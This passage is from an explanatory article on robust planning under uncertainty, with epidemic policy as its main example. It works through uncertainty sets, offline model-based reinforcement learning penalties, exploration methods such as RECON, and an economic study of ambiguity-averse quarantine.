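| This week | Action | Best estimate | Uncertainty set |
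|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Stay open | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Low | Restrict | 5% | 0% to 10% |
| High | Stay open | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| High | Restrict | 30% | 20% to 50% |

Two decisions remain. After the second, the government scores 10 if infections are low and 0 if they are high, and later points count in full. The planner works backwards from the last decision. High infections are always worse, so the opponent always picks the top of the range:

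- Low, stay open: 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16
- Low, restrict: 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15
- High, stay open: 0 + 0 × 10 = 0
- High, restrict: −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1

With one decision left, low infections are therefore worth 16 and high infections 1. The planner uses these values for the decision before:

- Low, stay open: 10 + 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 1 = 20
- Low, restrict: 6 + 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 1 = 20.5
- High, stay open: 0 + 0 × 16 + 1 × 1 = 1
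- High, restrict: −4 + 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5

If infections are low now, the robust plan is to restrict this week and open next week if they are still low. A planner who trusts the best estimates would stay open both weeks and expect 25 points.

If the best estimates are right, the robust plan scores 23.25 instead of 25. If the worst case is right, it scores 20.5 instead of 20. Because the possible loss of 1.75 points is larger than the possible gain of half a point, the robust plan raises the expected score only if the worst case has a probability above 78%.

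### What the guarantee covers

If the true probabilities for every state and action lie in the uncertainty set, the robust policy's real expected value is at least the value the planner computed, because that value is the lowest the policy can have under any model in the set. In the example, the government can expect at least 20.5 points for any probabilities within the ranges, even if they change from week to week.

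This guarantee avoids the optimizer's curse. If the set contains the true model, the lower limit holds for every policy at once, including the one the search selects, so comparing more policies does not make the limit less reliable.

The guarantee concerns the average outcome, so bad luck can still produce a lower score. The robust policy may also do worse in reality than other policies, as it does against the ordinary plan in the example if the best estimates are right. The guarantee holds only if the planner has the right rewards and the states include everything that matters for the future.

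### Why independent worst cases are too cautious

The equation takes the worst case for each state and action separately, so the opponent's choice in one situation does not limit its choices in any other. Theorists call an uncertainty set with this property rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, shows how this property lets planners adapt the standard algorithms.

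Rectangularity greatly reduces the computation needed. With 100 state-action pairs and two candidate distributions for each, there are more than 10³⁰ complete models, but each update needs only 200 small calculations. In Iyengar's tests with 500 states and ten actions, robust planning took just under twice as long as ordinary planning.

The drawback is that the separate worst cases can contradict one another. Iyengar's example is a two-step version of the Ellsberg urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is yellow, and reveals its colour later. A bet that pays if the ball is black or yellow has exactly a two in three chance of winning, whatever the proportions.

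A planner who works backwards through the two steps values this bet at zero. If the ball is not yellow, the worst case is an urn without black balls, so the ball is red and the bet loses. One step earlier, the worst case is an urn without yellow balls, so the ball can't be yellow and the planner expects that loss. Each urn is possible, but the zero value depends on both worst cases, and no urn lacks both black and yellow balls.

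Epidemic data create the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people have died, and the records fit either 100,000 infections with a 1% death rate or 20,000 infections with a 5% death rate. A planner who assumes the worst number of infections at one step and the worst death rate at another prepares for 5,000 deaths, although both explanations imply only 1,000.

The opponent can also change the probabilities every week. Nilim and El Ghaoui would prefer to assume an unknown but fixed model, because it is easier to build a statistically sound set of possible models in that case. But planning against a fixed model seems computationally hard, so they let the model vary and accept the extra caution. With discounting, the effect of this choice on the best achievable value shrinks as the horizon grows.

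Iyengar proves that, when planning continues indefinitely, the two assumptions give the same value to any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. This removes the extra caution about changes over time, but the worst cases for different states can still contradict each other.

A planner who expects the opponent to choose afresh each week also can't learn anything from last week. In such a model, there would be no value in trying a measure in one region to see whether it works. This kind of robust planning therefore overlooks reducing uncertainty as one of the best ways to deal with it.

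In one intermediate version, the opponent still chooses separately for each state but must choose jointly for all the actions in that state. According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), linking the choices makes the results less conservative and the computation harder. Grand-Clément also covers sets known as "lightning does not strike twice", which limit how many states can be at their worst.

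### How large the set should be

A planner can size the set from records. Suppose the records contain n cases of a state and action, and p̂ is the share of those cases that led to each next state. Iyengar's set holds every distribution p for which

D(p, p̂) ≤ c/(2n)

D is the relative entropy from the exponential rule. The number c comes from a standard statistical table (the chi-squared distribution) and depends on the desired confidence and the number of possible next states. For 95% confidence and two next states, c is 3.84. If infections were high after 20% of the recorded weeks, the formula gives:

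| Recorded weeks | 95% set for the chance of high infections |
|---|---|
| 25 | 6% to 37% |
| 100 | 13% to 28% |
| 400 | 16% to 24% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many records, and 400 weeks is almost eight years.

This set is closely related to the exponential rule. If t is the limit on D and L is the loss, the worst average loss in the set is

min over θ of [ (1/θ) ln E[exp(θL)] + t/θ ]

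The first term is the exponential rule's score. A planner using the rule directly must choose the degree of caution, θ, by judgement. Here the planner chooses a confidence level instead, and the calculation determines θ.

More detailed models need much larger sets. With 100 possible next states, c is about 123, or 32 times as large as with two, and each state also has fewer records. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) criticizes another common type of set because its size grows in proportion to the number of states. It proposes starting from a prior and finding the smallest set that still gives the desired confidence. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) finds that such sets can be much less conservative if the prior is informative, but they take more computation. However, a wrong prior can make the set too small, and planners facing a new virus have little basis for choosing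 a good one.

Simple ranges for each probability, like those in the two-week example, are easy to explain but can be a poor choice when there are many next states. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that such ranges may represent statistical uncertainty badly and lead to very conservative policies. The opponent can push many probabilities to the ends of their ranges at once, even if the records make that combination very unlikely.

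Even if each set has 95% confidence, the confidence that all of them hold at once can also be much lower. If a model has 100 pairs of state and action with independent errors, the chance that all 100 sets contain the true values is 0.6%. Raising that chance to 95% requires about 99.95% confidence for each pair, which makes the sets in the table roughly 1.8 times as wide. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) avoids this problem by building a single region that has a chosen probability of containing all the unknown parameters at once.

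Iyengar tested 95% sets on randomly generated problems in which the planner must decide when to stop a changing process. If the estimated probabilities were exactly right, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one. In the worst case, it earned more than two and a half times as much. But the worst case came from the same sets used to choose the robust policy, so that policy could not lose the comparison. The 15% loss is therefore a fairer measure of caution's downside than the larger figure is of its benefit.

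All of these methods assume the future will follow the same probabilities as the records. If people change their behaviour, as in the Lucas critique, more records will only shrink the set around the wrong probabilities.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Counting cases does not work for a robot or a detailed epidemic model, because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. Planners with learned transition models often use penalties instead. MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) subtracts a multiple of the model's estimated error from the reward at every step. MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) trains several models and ends the simulated episode, with a low reward, wherever their predictions differ too much. Later methods still use these ideas.

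The penalty can give a lower limit on the real return. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so all future rewards together are worth at most H, the effective horizon. Let u(s, a) be the model's estimated error for state s and action a. The estimate is valid if the model never puts more than a share u(s, a) of its probability on the wrong next states.

Now imagine a future that follows the model for the first few steps and reality after that. Letting it follow the model for one more step changes a single transition. At most a share u of the probability moves to the wrong states, and what comes next is worth between 0 and H, so the expected value rises by at most γuH, discounted to the time of that step. Starting from a completely real future and switching one step at a time gives

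value in the model ≤ real value + γH × (average discounted sum of u in the model)

Moving the last term to the other side gives

real value ≥ value in the model with reward r − λu, where λ = γH

MOPO maximizes the right-hand side if λ is at least this large. The reasoning resembles that of the simulation lemma, which uses the largest error anywhere, but this bound counts only errors in situations the policy reaches in the model.

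With a discount factor of 0.9, H is 10 and λ is 9. Suppose a planner compares a policy that keeps infections low with one that lets them surge:

| | Keep infections low | Allow a surge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step in the model | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Value without a penalty | 6 | 9 |
| Valid error estimate, u | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Reward per step after the penalty | 0.51 | 0 |
| Lower limit on the real value | 5.1 | 0 |

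The penalty leads the planner to keep infections low rather than allow a surge, and the plan's expected real value is then at least 5.1.

MOReL guarantees that the states it cuts off can't make a policy look better than it is, if stopping an episode earns the lowest possible reward from then on. Errors below the cut-off can still inflate the policy's estimated value by up to the amount in the simulation lemma.

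Both guarantees depend on a valid error estimate, and nobody knows the true error of a learned model. Programs estimate it from several models trained on the same records, for instance by measuring how much their predictions differ. In the earlier example, all the records came from weeks with free hospital beds, so every model may underestimate deaths in full hospitals by the same amount. Their predictions would then differ little, and u for the surge might be 0.01 instead of 0.1. That raises the surge's penalized value to 8.1, and the planner chooses it. If the surge's real value is 3, the supposed lower limit is too high by more than 5.

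Iyengar's sets handle missing data better. If there are no records for a state and action, n is zero and the limit on D is infinite, so the set contains every possible distribution.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sims and colleagues described a failure that occurs even without model error. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, existing offline model-based methods still failed. These methods use short rollouts that start from recorded states. Some states appear only at the end of a rollout, so training uses their estimated values to update the values of earlier states but never corrects the estimates themselves. If one of these estimates is too high, the policy learns to steer towards that state, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

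With a perfect model, u is zero everywhere, so a penalty on model error does nothing about this. Sims and colleagues instead propose making the value estimates more cautious by training several and using the lowest. Their explanation fits Ni and colleagues' finding that versions of their method with short rollouts badly overestimated future reward.

### When caution prevents learning

A cautious policy avoids situations that the model predicts poorly. If the same policy collects the new data, the model never improves in those situations. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that learn by imitating an expert, calls this a blind spot. It shows that low error on a policy's usual path ensures low error after a disturbance only if the usual path also covers the states that the disturbance leads to.

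The RECON method uses two policies. The main policy avoids uncertainty and is the only one the robot uses after training. The second explores, earning a bonus for reaching states where the models disagree. The bonus is larger if the main policy is likely to get back to expert-like behaviour from there. In a 500-step training episode, the exploring policy controls 150 steps, in bursts of ten.

Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, a cautious method that trains its final policy towards the same objective but lets that policy collect the data. They used eight simulated tasks, with three training runs each. With RECON, success rose from 41% to 100% in one maze and from 30% to 70% at closing a tap, but fell from 75% to 70% at pressing a handle. Removing the condition about getting back made later performance worse, most clearly in walking and in one of the mazes. Uncertainty alone apparently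 sent the robot to new but irrelevant states.

The same principle could guide epidemic trials. A government could relax a measure in a region where infections are low and it could reimpose the measure in time, and so learn something that no cautious national policy would reveal. But RECON uses its own learned model to predict whether the robot can get back, and that model is least reliable in unfamiliar states. Although predicted and real recoveries were strongly correlated in the robot tests, a government that misjudged a recovery could not restart the episode.

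### Doubt about the disease and doubt about the economy

Robust planning does not always lead to stricter measures, because a planner may be unsure about the costs of a lockdown as well as the danger of the virus. The economists Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis studied both uncertainties in *Epidemic responses under uncertainty* (2023), using a model that combines an SIR epidemic with an economy. The planner in the model chooses what share of the population to quarantine, and expects a vaccine and cure after about a year.

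The planner considers 16 models, which combine two values for each of four unknowns: R0 (1.5 or 4.5), the initial share of infected people who die (0.5% or 2%), how well quarantine works, and how much it damages productivity. When the planner knows which model is right, the best policy ranges from no quarantine to isolating up to 80% of the population, and quarantine can last almost a year.

The economists then compared two planners who did not know the true parameter values. Both started by giving the 16 models equal weight. One averaged over the models, while the other was averse to ambiguity and used a version of the exponential rule, in which an imagined opponent shifts weight towards the most harmful models as the epidemic develops. In the simulated epidemic, the true values lay roughly in the middle of the ranges.

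| | Averaging planner | Ambiguity-averse planner |
|---|---|---|
| Share in quarantine at the start | 0% | About 25% |
| Highest share in quarantine | About 50%, near week 8 | Just over 60%, near week 10 |
| End of quarantine | About week 15 | Just before week 25 |
| Peak share infected | About 15% | Below 10% |
| Share of the population that dies | About 1.5% | 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points lower |

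A March 2024 revision of *Epidemic responses under uncertainty* has slightly different figures, with quarantine starting at 20% and lasting beyond week 25.

The economists conclude that doubt about the disease and about how well quarantine works made the policy stricter, while doubt about economic damage made it looser. Overall, the policy became stricter. The conclusion about how well quarantine works is hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison of known models, in which less effective quarantine generally led to less quarantine. The main results also come from varying all four doubts at once, so they do not show how much each one contributed.

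To check that the averse planner's worst case was plausible, the economists calculated how often a statistician would confuse it with the original average. The chance of a mistake stayed above 10% throughout, so the data would not have clearly ruled out the worst case.

The first version of *Epidemic responses under uncertainty*, a working paper from May 2020, used nine models and left out uncertainty about economic costs. It emphasized a different finding, that the effect of ambiguity aversion depended on the planner's initial error. When the planner started by underestimating a severe virus, ambiguity aversion moved the quarantine close to what a planner who knew the truth would have chosen. Ambiguity aversion changed almost nothing when the planner started by overestimating a mild virus, and the quarantine was too strict with or without it.

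That version made caution appear to have no downside when it turned out to be unnecessary. But it left out uncertainty about economic costs, so the planner could not account for the possibility that quarantine might be more harmful than expected. In the 2023 paper, caution led to a much longer quarantine even though the equal weights were right on average.

Several assumptions push the net result towards stricter measures:

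- Deaths reduce the workforce permanently, but productivity recovers once quarantine ends. The model has no lasting damage from lost schooling or bankrupt businesses.
- The doubts differ in size. The higher R0 is three times the lower one and the higher death rate four times the lower one, but the predicted loss of output from isolating half the population for six weeks ranges only from 6.25% to about 9%.
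- The death rate rises with the number of infections and doubles when 20% of the population is infected, which makes underestimating the virus especially costly.
- The planner never learns which model is right. In the 2020 simulation of a severe virus, the planner moved towards the severe models as infections rose, then drifted back towards the mild one as they fell.

Another simplification works in the opposite direction, because the main model counts a death only as lost production and consumption. The economists expect that valuing life itself would strengthen their result. The paper gives good reasons why uncertainty about a virus does not by itself justify waiting. But it does not show that robust planning would favour strict measures if lockdowns could cause lasting harm and the planner was as unsure about that harm as about the virus.

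### When the truth lies outside the set

A new variant can make every model in the set wrong. The 2023 paper argues that its reasoning also applies to new strains, but a planner can include a strain only by assuming a range for its properties. Variants that nobody anticipated repeatedly made the Scenario Modeling Hub's scenarios outdated.

Suppose a variant arrives in the two-week example and raises the chance of high infections to 80% if the government stays open while infections are low, 50% if it restricts while they are low, and 80% if it restricts while they are high. The robust plan's expected score falls to 11, well below the guaranteed minimum of 20.5 that the planner had computed. The ordinary plan scores 10.8, so the robust plan is only 0.2 points better, whereas under the best estimates it was 1.75 points worse. A larger set of probabilities would have covered the variant, but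 a set large enough to cover every possible variant would justify severe restrictions all the time.

Officials can at least check whether the set of models still fits. In the example, every model in the set gives at most a 10% chance that a week of restrictions starting with low infections will end with high infections. The chance of this happening in three of four separate regions is therefore below 0.4%. If it does happen, the planner should stop relying on the guarantee and rebuild the set, even without knowing what has changed.

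In the meantime, feedback rules still give some protection if data arrive in time, because they tighten restrictions whatever caused the rise.

Spare capacity also helps against dangers that nobody has modelled. If infections double every five days and a government keeps them at one eighth of what its hospitals can handle, an uncontrolled rise takes about 15 days to fill the hospitals. Officials relying on case reports that are two weeks old would see the rise only about a day before the hospitals fill, whereas test results that are two days old would give them almost two weeks to act.
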